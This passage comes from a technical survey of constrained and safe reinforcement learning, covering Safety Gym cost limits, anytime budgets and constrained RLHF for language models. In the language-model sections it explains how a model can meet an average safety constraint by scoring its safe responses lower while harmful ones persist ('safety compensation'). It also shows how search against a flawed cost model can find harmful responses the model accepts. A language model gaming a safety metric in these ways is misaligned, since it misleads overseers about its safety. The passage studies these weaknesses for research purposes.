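The shields and following distances in the previous section need a model of traffic, or at least firm limits on how other drivers behave. Much of safe reinforcement learning assumes only that the learner receives a cost signal, such as 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle, and must keep the total cost of a run within a budget B. If the budget applies only on average, some runs may exceed it by a wide margin. Applying it at every moment of every run means that no run may exceed it, but the learner then has to keep track of its total cost so far, and the best policy becomes much harder to compute.

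### Safety Gym and the average limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration and built a set of simulated tasks, Safety Gym, to measure progress on it. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), contrasts this approach with giving a car a fixed penalty for crashes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for each collision until the car meets that rate.

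Safety Gym had three robots: a simple point that turns and moves forward, a small wheeled car, and a four-legged robot named Doggo. Each could be given one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons, or pushing a box to a target, all while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. With two levels of clutter, this made 18 environments. The layout changed at random in every episode so that a robot could not memorise it.

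In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to its cost. The expected cost of an episode had to be at most 25, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. The average is taken over layouts, chance events and the policy's random choices. A robot that has no unsafe contact for 39 episodes and then has it at every step of the fortieth averages exactly 25, so it meets the limit.

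Ray and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the cost limit. The Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others published in 2017, calculates a new penalty at every update and aims to keep each successive policy within the limit. The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms that ignore costs. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as percentages of PPO's result.

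| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up at least two thirds of the reward. CPO earned far more reward but exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in the approximations CPO uses in practice. Doggo learned to walk well when it could ignore costs but earned almost no reward under the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues warned that the figures may not show the best each method could do, because they tuned each algorithm by hand and trained it three times per environment.

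The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that met the limit exactly throughout would still have been in unsafe contact with obstacles for 250,000 steps. Ray and colleagues note that robots trained with standard methods that don't store past data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

They also respond to the more basic objection that constraints may only move the problem of specifying what people want, since someone still has to specify the cost function and a mistake there can make the agent unsafe. They reply that a learner can infer costs from human feedback just as it can infer rewards, and that costs should transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

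Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced Safety Gym's successor in *Safety-Gymnasium*. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, they redesigned the original environments, fixed bugs and added new environments, including tasks that set a safe speed. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses Safety Gym's average limit of 25 to compare methods. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark designed for faster training, also counts rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted area toward a robot's limit. Users can make the limit stricter or looser.

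### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

To judge safety during training, Ray and colleagues used the average cost per step over the whole training run. They acknowledged that a robot whose cost swings widely from episode to episode can have the same average as a steady one. Theoretical guarantees had a similar weakness. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished two ways of adding up violations over K episodes, where C_k is the expected cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode k:

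Signed sum: (C_1 − B) + … + (C_K − B)

Sum without cancelling: max(0, C_1 − B) + … + max(0, C_K − B)

If the limit is 25, an episode with an expected cost of 0 cancels one with an expected cost of 50 in the signed sum. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". A bound on a sum that doesn't allow cancellation also bounds the signed sum, but the reverse is false.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four learning algorithms, and all the bounds they proved grew with the square root of K. Two of the algorithms plan each episode with a linear programme, which finds the best probabilities of visiting each state and taking each action, given optimistic estimates of rewards and costs. Efroni and colleagues could bound the sum without cancelling for these two. The other two use the Lagrangian method, which needs less computation because it turns each episode into an ordinary problem with a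 penalty. They could bound only the signed sum for this pair, and they left open whether a stronger result was possible. The question mattered because many practical algorithms are based on the Lagrangian method.

The weakness comes from how the fine changes. Suppose a robot can choose between a fast policy, which earns 10 and costs 50 per episode, and a careful one, which earns 4 and costs nothing. If the fine is λ per unit of cost, the fast policy is better after fines when 10 − 50λ is more than 4, which means λ is below 0.12. The fine starts at zero, rises by 0.001 for each unit of cost above 25, and falls by 0.001 for each unit below.

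After five fast episodes the fine is 0.125, and the robot switches to the careful policy. One careful episode brings the fine back to 0.1, so the robot returns to the fast policy, and it alternates between the two from then on. After 1,000 episodes the signed sum is 100, so the average excess is 0.1 per episode, and this average keeps shrinking as training continues. The sum without cancelling is 12,550 and grows by 25 every two episodes.

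*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a partial answer to the open question. Its algorithm stops the oscillation and has a bound that doesn't rely on cancelling, but it has to solve a harder optimisation problem in each episode. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) then proved such a bound for an efficient method that updates the policy and the fine together. The method adds a small reward for keeping the policy random and pulls the fine slightly towards zero at each update. In the example, the robot would shift gradually between the two policies and settle on a mixture, instead of jumping from one to the other when the fine crosses 0.12.

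In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard method kept breaking the limit throughout, while the modified method's oscillations died down. Changing the learning rate affected the frequency of the standard method's oscillations but not their size.

The bound of Müller and colleagues on the sum without cancelling grows in proportion to K^0.93, so halving the bound on the average violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound that grows with the square root of K. Their algorithm did better in simulation than the bound guarantees, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) has since achieved the square-root rate with another method that updates the policy directly. Signed sums are still used, for example by Zuo and He (2025) in *Ensuring Safety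 in an Uncertain Environment*, which studies a learner that must estimate the threshold itself from data.

If safe episodes can't offset violations in the total, a bound on that total limits how many episodes can exceed the limit by a large amount. For example, if the violations over 10,000 episodes add up to 1,000, at most 200 episodes exceeded the limit by 5 or more. Individual episodes can still be unsafe. Müller and colleagues explain that a learner can't explore an unknown constrained MDP without violations unless it has further information, for the same reason that the car on a new road needed a known safe action.

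It also does not remove the average inside each episode, because C_k is itself an expectation. Suppose the robot starts tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the fast and the careful policy. Its expected cost is then 25 in every episode, so neither sum grows any further. Yet half of its episodes still cost 50, as they did when it was alternating.

### A budget that holds at every moment

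McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove this last average. They require that

P(c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1

where c_t is the cost actually incurred at step t and H is the number of steps in a run. The reward is still an average over runs, but the cost is not. There is also no δ, because the policy must keep to the budget with certainty.

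Their example is a car that has to travel between two cities as quickly as possible. The cost of a road is the fuel it uses, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a filling station has a negative cost. If the tank holds 50 litres, the first two roads use 30 litres each, and a station after them adds 40, the accumulated cost is 30, then 60, then 20. The final cost is within the budget, but the car runs out of fuel on the second road. A plan that uses less than 50 litres on average also fails on a day when the car needs 60.

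A smaller example shows how the anytime budget differs from the average one. The budget B is 1. At step 1, the agent incurs a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. At step 2, it can choose to incur a further cost of 1 to earn a reward of 1.

| Policy at step 2 | Expected reward | Expected total cost | Total cost in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only if step 1 was free | 0.5 | 1 | Always 1 |
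| Ignore step 1 and pay half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half, 2 in a quarter |

The two policies have the same expected reward and expected cost, so a limit on average cost allows either both or neither. But the one that ignores step 1 exceeds the budget in a quarter of runs.

Tightening the average limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 0.6, an agent that ignores what happened at step 1 can still pay 10% of the time, which puts it over budget in 5% of runs. Only a limit of 0.5 prevents this, but then the agent can never pay, so it earns nothing. If the prize at step 2 were a million, the agent would give up half a million on average. McMahan and Zhu prove in general that policies that don't track past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

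Under an anytime budget, a small change in the numbers can also change the best achievable reward sharply. If the cost at step 2 rises from 1 to 1.01, the agent can no longer incur it without exceeding the budget, and the reward falls from 0.5 to 0. Under the average limit, the agent would only have to incur the cost slightly less often, and its reward would fall to about 0.495. Linear programming, the usual way to solve problems with an average limit, relies on this gradual change, so it doesn't work for anytime budgets.

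### Adding accumulated cost to the state

McMahan and Zhu turn the problem into an ordinary MDP, with no constraint, in three steps.

1. They add the accumulated cost to the state. The car's state becomes its location together with the fuel it has used. In the two-step example, the agent is now in one of two different states at step 2, one with an accumulated cost of 0 and the other with 1.

2. They remove every action that could break the budget. An action stays available only if the accumulated cost plus the highest cost the action might incur is at most B. In the example, paying remains available at an accumulated cost of 0 and disappears at 1.

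3. They solve what is left with any standard method, such as working backwards from the last step. Paying is worth 1 at an accumulated cost of 0, and the agent gets nothing at 1, so the expected reward from the start is 0.5.

The second step checks only one action ahead. A car might have enough fuel to reach a village with no filling station, but not enough to leave it. The third step handles such dead ends by giving a value of minus infinity to any state with no available action, and to any action with even a small chance of leading to such a state. The solution therefore avoids them whenever it can. If the starting state itself has a value of minus infinity, no policy can keep to the budget.

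The resulting policy doesn't need to randomise. If a random policy always stays within the budget, the agent can replace each random choice with the best of its possible outcomes without breaking the budget or losing expected reward. An average limit can require randomising, as it did for the robot with a fast and a careful policy, which needed a coin toss to get the most reward at an expected cost of 25.

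A forerunner appeared two years earlier in *Sauté RL: Almost Surely Safe Reinforcement Learning Using State Augmentation* (2022), listed in *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. This works with neural networks and continuous states, where removing actions one by one is impractical, but a finite penalty again lets the learner exceed the budget if the reward is high enough. Later methods track a safety budget in the same way while a language model generates text.

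The method in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also keeps a running total and sets a limit of zero on the expected excess over a budget b:

E[max(0, total cost − b)] ≤ 0

The excess can't be negative, so runs under budget can't offset runs over it. Requiring the average excess to be zero therefore requires the total to stay at or below b with probability 1. A trained network meets this condition only approximately, and success on the benchmark still means an expected cost of at most 25. Users can change b without retraining.

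If the agent doesn't know the MDP, it can learn a policy for the enlarged state with any standard learning algorithm. But it can remove unsafe actions only if it knows the highest cost each might incur. McMahan and Zhu's guarantee covers only the finished policy, and they describe learning without any violation during training as an open question.

### Hard problems and close approximations

The enlarged problem can have many more states. If a car's fuel is measured in whole litres and its tank holds 50, there are 51 possible levels of accumulated cost, so the number of states grows by a factor of 51. If every road uses a different fractional amount, almost every combination of roads can produce a different total. With two possible actions at each step, there can be 32,768 totals after 15 steps. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the exact method took about a minute on a problem of that length.

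They prove that some such difficulty is unavoidable by showing that an anytime budget can encode the knapsack problem, in which a traveller must choose items of the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The corresponding MDP has one state and offers one item per step. Taking an item gives a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, leaving it gives neither, and the budget is the weight limit. Each policy that doesn't randomise corresponds to a selection of items, and it keeps to the budget exactly when the selection is within the weight limit. An algorithm that found the best policy would therefore solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

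Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and value 7, and two with weight 5 and value 5 each. The best selection that always stays within the limit is the two lighter items, with a total value of 10. Under an average limit, the agent can do better by always taking the heavy item and taking one of the lighter ones 80% of the time. Its expected weight is 10 and its expected value is 11, but in 80% of runs it carries a weight of 11. Average limits are easier to optimise because the agent can in effect take a fraction of an item.

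McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that stays within all of them. For example, suppose a hybrid car has 5 units of petrol and 5 units of battery charge, and the legs of its journey need 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 units. Each leg has to run entirely on one or the other. The journey needs 10 units in total, so the car can finish only if it divides the legs into two groups that each need exactly 5, such as 3 + 2 and 2 + 2 + 1. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is known to be NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that found even a poor policy within both budgets would solve this problem, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reward within some percentage of the best unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions.

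One way around this is to let the agent exceed the budget slightly. McMahan and Zhu round the accumulated cost down at every step, which leaves far fewer totals to consider. If the agent may exceed the budget by 1 litre over 100 steps, they can round down to the nearest hundredth of a litre, because the 100 rounding errors add up to at most 1 litre. A 50-litre budget then has about 5,000 possible totals instead of an exponential number. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays strictly within the budget. In the experiments, a version that allowed a 10% excess solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

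Running the same algorithm with a budget of 49 litres keeps use strictly within 50. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy for a 49-litre tank, but this can be far less than the best for 50, because a small change in the budget can make the reward jump. In the two-step example, an agent that has to plan as though it had slightly less than 1 left to spend at step 2 can never pay. In the experiments, however, the strict version earned almost as much as the one that could exceed the budget.

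*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a better solution for a single budget. Its algorithm keeps strictly to the budget and comes as close to the best reward as the user wants, with computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required precision. It finds the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given reward, then chooses the highest reward whose cost fits the budget. In the knapsack example, the lightest selection worth at least 10 weighs 10, and the lightest worth at least 12 weighs 11, so the highest value within the weight limit is 10.

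In an MDP, the agent carries a demand for future reward as part of its state. When it acts, it divides the demand among the possible next states so that the expected reward still meets it. In the two-step example, the agent can meet a demand of 0.5 by demanding 1 after a free first step and 0 after a costly one, which keeps the total cost from ever exceeding 1. To meet a demand of 0.6, it would also have to earn some reward after a costly first step, bringing the total cost to 2. There are too many ways to divide a demand to check them all, so the algorithm considers the next states one at a time, as standard knapsack methods do with items. It also rounds the demands, which affects only the reward and leaves the budget intact.

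McMahan's algorithm is consistent with both hardness results. The knapsack argument rules out an efficient way to find the exact optimum, but efficient methods can get arbitrarily close to the best knapsack selection. The result about two or more budgets rules out approximation too, because even finding an acceptable policy is hard. With one budget, this is easy because the agent can work backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. McMahan states that his method can't handle more than one such constraint, as the hardness result implies.

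It also can't handle a single constraint that may fail with a small probability. Finding even one deterministic policy that satisfies such a chance constraint is NP-hard. When the budget must hold with certainty, the agent can check each possible future separately. If it may exceed the budget in 5% of runs, it has to decide in which futures to do so, and its choice in one branch affects how much risk it can take in all the others. Replacing certainty with a probability of 1 − δ therefore gives the agent more freedom but can make good policies harder to compute.

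### Within the limit at every training update

A third kind of guarantee still limits the average cost, but does so for every policy the learner uses during training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres and colleagues, uses "anytime" in this sense.

Let V(θ) be the policy's expected cost minus its limit, where θ stands for the policy's parameters. A negative V means that the policy has room to spare. If the algorithm knew V and its gradient ∇V exactly, it would choose new parameters y that satisfy

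αh·V(θ) + ∇V(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖² / (2h) ≤ 0

where α and h are positive constants and αh is less than 1. The middle term is the change in V that the gradient predicts, and the last term allows for errors in that prediction, which grow with the length of the step. If h is small enough, the condition implies that V(y) ≤ (1 − αh)·V(θ). This has the same form as the barrier condition for the car approaching a wall, with the policy's room to spare in place of distance.

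In effect, the algorithm is a Lagrangian method that recalculates the fine and the step size at every update so that the next policy stays within the limit. A standard Lagrangian method that starts with too low a fine will break the limit during training. CPO was also meant to avoid this. Mestres and colleagues note that its exact update would, but that the practical version uses approximations that can break the limit. This agrees with what Ray and colleagues observed in Safety Gym.

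The learner has to estimate V and its gradient from complete runs, and with enough runs the next policy is within the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. To cover 1,000 updates with a total failure probability of 5%, the union bound requires a δ of 0.000025. The required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each update needs fewer than three times as many runs as it would if the 5% applied to it alone. Getting close to the limit increases the number of runs more. When the updates are small, halving the margin below the limit roughly quadruples the number needed, and the policies with the highest reward often lie right at the limit.

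Unlike the anytime budget of McMahan and Zhu, this guarantee covers all of training, but it restricts individual runs much less. In the two-step example with an expected-cost limit of 1, the policy that ignores the first step exactly meets the limit. A learner could use that policy throughout training, satisfy the guarantee at every update, and still exceed a budget of 1 in a quarter of its runs.

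The gap narrows if the cost is the number of steps spent outside a safe region. In their later paper on learning from old data, Mestres and colleagues point out that a strict enough limit on the expected number of such steps also keeps the probability of ever leaving the region during a run below a chosen level. The learner still has to complete many runs before each update, and each run carries that risk. If the level is 1% per run, the system could leave the safe region in an average of ten out of 1,000 training runs, even if every update has succeeded.

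## Language models: safe on average or safe on every prompt

Researchers who apply constrained reinforcement learning to language models have mostly limited expected cost, as Safety Gym did for robots. The language model is the policy. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward measures how helpful the finished response is. The risk is the response's cost, a harmfulness score assigned by a separate model. The threshold is usually zero, so a violation is a response with a positive cost. An average constraint limits the mean of this cost over prompts and the responses the model might give to each.

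### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison combines helpfulness and safety into one judgment. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe, so the person comparing them has to decide which matters more.

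In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learns from the rankings which of two responses is more harmful, and from the labels to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

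Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a limit on every response:

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model can give

They then replaced it with an average constraint:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The expectation covers both prompts and responses, and the designer sets the margin d. They used an expectation because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". Training uses only a few of the responses a model could give to a prompt, but that sample is enough to estimate an average, which is all the Lagrangian method needs.

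Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model. Between rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. Dai and colleagues then compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100 per unit of cost, and none of the fixed penalties balanced helpfulness and safety as well.

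### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of the average constraint "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have safety costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the average constraint even though its second response is unsafe.

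Negative costs make this worse than in Safety Gym, where an episode can't cost less than zero, so one safe episode can offset an excess of at most 25. The cost model can score a response below zero, so a response at −10 cancels two at +5, and one at −20 cancels four. A language model can therefore meet the limit by making its safe responses score even lower, without changing its harmful ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. Once the average is within the limit, the Lagrangian penalty falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. When they penalised each unsafe response instead, the number of unsafe responses in the training batches fell. They found the same pattern starting from a model with an average cost near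 zero.

### Counting only the positive part of each cost

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(0, C). The two responses in the example then count as 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 is above the threshold. As with the excess over a budget in the previous section, the average can be zero only if the probability of an unsafe response is zero.

At each update, the model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm divides the responses into safe and unsafe ones. For safe responses, it considers only helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it uses the weighted objective

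(helpfulness − λ·cost) / (1 + λ)

Helpfulness and cost have equal weight when λ = 1, and cost has 90% of the weight when λ = 9. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike in the Lagrangian method, safe responses can't lower λ.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains a model directly on preference pairs for safety and helpfulness, one after the other. The two columns of safety rates come from different judges and mostly different prompts.

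| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
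| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of safety compensation. Its average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, yet 23% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to 8.5%. It also had the lowest average cost on both models and did not make them less helpful.

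RePO still left 3.9% of Alpaca's responses above the threshold. If a user sends 20 prompts like those in the test set, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 55%.

A training penalty can't rule out harmful responses. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a limit on every response, but the proof lets λ grow without bound, while the algorithm caps it. With a finite λ, a harmful response can still be helpful enough to outweigh the penalty. Training also penalises only the responses it samples for prompts in the training set. And because a language model normally draws each token from a distribution that gives every token some probability, training can make a harmful response very unlikely but not impossible. Ruling it out requires checking the text as the model produces it.

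### A safety budget for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that controls how a language model generates text without changing the model. InferenceGuard gives each response a safety budget and adds the accumulated cost to the state, as with the anytime budgets in the previous section, but later costs can count for less than earlier ones.

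In the theory, a response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty, so any policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget almost surely (with probability 1). The limit applies to each response, with no allowed failure probability δ.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the algorithm finds the best one. It also assumes that the model's internal state contains all the information needed to work out future text and costs. Costs must not be negative, because a negative cost for a harmless opening could offset the cost of a harmful passage later in the same response.

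The working version replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and the optimal policy with a search. The search generates several candidate passages, keeps the most promising and continues from those. A small neural network, trained on complete responses, predicts whether each partial response will finish within the budget. If no candidate looks safe, the search samples again, avoiding the tokens it has already tried. The search can run out of attempts, and the network's predictions can be wrong, so the theorem does not cover the responses that users would receive.

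With a budget of 10, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses stayed within the limit. The other 9% exceeded it, so the working version can fall far short of an almost-sure guarantee. On Beaver-7B-v3, which Dai and colleagues had already trained for safety in three rounds, the rate was 100%. The test set has 3,400 samples, and even if these were independent trials, finding no violations would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.09%. Ji and colleagues do not claim that the guarantee covers jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

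*Anchored Decoding* (2026) also sets a budget for each response, but measures a different risk: how far a model's output may depart from that of a second model considered safe from copyright problems. For every prompt and response, the combined system guarantees

probability of the response ≤ e^K × its probability under the safe model

where K is the budget. If K is 5 and the safe model would reproduce a protected passage once in a million attempts, the combined system does so at most 148 times in a million. The budget grows by a fixed allowance with each token, and any unused allowance carries over. With an allowance of 0.05 per token, a response that matches the safe model exactly for nine tokens can spend up to 0.5 on the tenth, minus a deduction that depends on the prompt. The guarantee involves no harmfulness score, but it is only as good as the safe model.

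### Stronger guarantees about averages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a model meets the limit on average cost in training but exceeds it on new prompts. The algorithm sets aside some of the prompts, trains a model on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of cost, and then tests the model on the prompts it set aside. It releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

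The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a δ probability of releasing a model whose average cost is above the limit. This probability applies to one complete training procedure, not to each response. The guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the algorithm never released a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

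Even when we are highly confident that a model is safe on average, many of its individual responses can be unsafe. Suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −0.8, so the model passes easily. But if the costs are normally distributed, 46% of the responses are unsafe.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that applies only above the threshold, but they average the costs before taking the positive part, whereas RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then averages. For costs of −10 and +5, averaging first gives a penalty of zero. Their cost scores run only from 0 to 1, which limits how much a safe response can offset, but a threshold of 0.1 would still let one response in ten be certain to do harm. They state that their constraint holds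 in expectation and not for each sample, because a limit on every response would make training depend on the single worst violation.

An average can also hide rare, severe harm, as with the car on the blind bend. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher than the reference model's at the median, at the maximum and at every point in between.

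In practice, the constraint adds up the improvements across the distribution and requires the total to reach a set level. It does not subtract the losses where the new model is worse, and the paper acknowledges that the total alone does not prove the new model is better throughout. A model could meet the constraint by improving its milder responses while its worst ones became more harmful. Designers can make this less likely by giving more weight to the most harmful responses. The method made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, but it limits the distribution of harm across responses rather than the harm of each one.

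Like InferenceGuard, several methods from 2026 work at inference time, but this alone does not turn an average constraint into a limit on each response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of prompts to find the penalty λ at which expected cost just meets the limit. The language model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

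For one Llama model, λ was 0.6. With that penalty, an unsafe response with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5 scores 7, so the system returns it instead of a safe response with a reward of 3 and a cost of −5, which scores 6. The link between λ and the average constraint is exact only for methods that sample whole responses. The paper describes using the same score to choose each token as a heuristic.

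*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a check on each response with a guarantee about average safety. Whenever the language model completes a claim, roughly a sentence, a second model called a guardrail evaluates it. If the guardrail flags the claim, the system deletes it and generates another.

They prove that the basic version gives the same result as drawing responses from the original model until the guardrail accepts one. The proof assumes that an unsafe claim makes the entire response unsafe, which may fail when a response quotes a dangerous myth to correct it. They calculate the accompanying certificate, a statistical upper bound, from the average risk on a set of test prompts. A response can therefore pass every check and still be harmful if the guardrail is wrong.

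### Errors in the cost model

Every limit in this section except the copyright guarantee applies to a harm score from a trained model. If that model gives a harmful response a low score, the response satisfies even an almost-sure constraint.

The labels behind these scores are uncertain. Crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. The cost model from the first round of training classified 95.62% of test responses correctly. Accuracy was about 85% for the models from the next two rounds and for a model trained on data from all three.

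Pandit and colleagues argue that the training method itself causes errors. When a cost model learns from five safe responses to the same prompt, it also has to rank them, which may push the least safe one above zero. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so in their account the rankings outweigh the labels. But the training formula that Dai and colleagues give counts the labels of both responses in every comparison, so the labels have as much influence as the rankings.

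The stronger evidence is how the cost model treats particular words. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response said this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. It scored 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" scored 0.70, also unsafe. Refusing is the obvious known safe action for a language model, but a system that relies on this cost model may not classify it as safe.

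They also had experts check responses to 1,000 prompts from their test set. For a model trained with Safe RLHF, the original cost model rated only 94 responses as safe, and the experts confirmed 86 of them. The cost model Pandit and colleagues built rated 786 as safe, and the experts confirmed 714. The original cost model therefore missed at least 88% of the safe responses.

Rating an unsafe response as safe is the more serious error for a safety guarantee. Of the responses each cost model rated as safe, the experts judged between 6% and 9% to be unsafe, depending on the cost model and on which language model wrote the responses. A system that released only responses below the cost threshold would have released these too.

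These figures come from the developers of a competing cost model, who chose many of the prompts to be difficult and counted any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe. Results on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, support their point about alarming words. The original cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 on two sets of responses, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for human judges and 0.91 and 0.96 for the competing model.

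Training or searching against a cost model can make its errors more common. If the cost model wrongly accepts a few harmful responses that earn a high reward, a method that searches for the most helpful response below the threshold will tend to find them. Peng and colleagues scaled their training signals partly to keep the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well. They used the same cost model to train RePO and to measure its 96% safety rate on Alpaca. GPT-4 rated only 72% of RePO's responses as safe, though on a mostly different set of prompts.

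A second judge isn't necessarily more reliable. When Chittepu and colleagues varied the penalty λ from 0 to 2, the learned scores for helpfulness and harm changed clearly, but the ratings from their GPT-4o-mini judge hardly changed. The judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores, which suggests that the judge was partly rating overall quality. They recommend using the learned scores to check whether a model meets its cost limit. This is a reasonable test of the optimisation, but it can't show whether the cost model has identified the harm correctly.

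Papers on these methods report safety rates, average scores and win rates on test prompts. Even when the limit applies to each response, they measure success as the share of responses that meet it. These rates depend heavily on the prompts. Human judges found 2.45% of responses harmful on Dai and colleagues' evaluation set after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues tested a model trained with Safe RLHF on 120 new jailbreak prompts, and their cost model rated 98 of the responses unsafe. Their own model gave 14 unsafe responses to the same prompts.

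## Testing new settings on patients and drones without an unsafe trial

A language model can produce thousands of harmful responses during training without any user seeing them, but the first human trial of a cancer drug tests every dose on a patient. Researchers in medicine and robotics have therefore developed methods that control the risk of each test while learning which settings are safe. Escalation with overdose control limits the chance of an overdose for each patient separately, while SafeOpt aims to avoid unsafe settings throughout the whole run.

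### Choosing the next patient's dose

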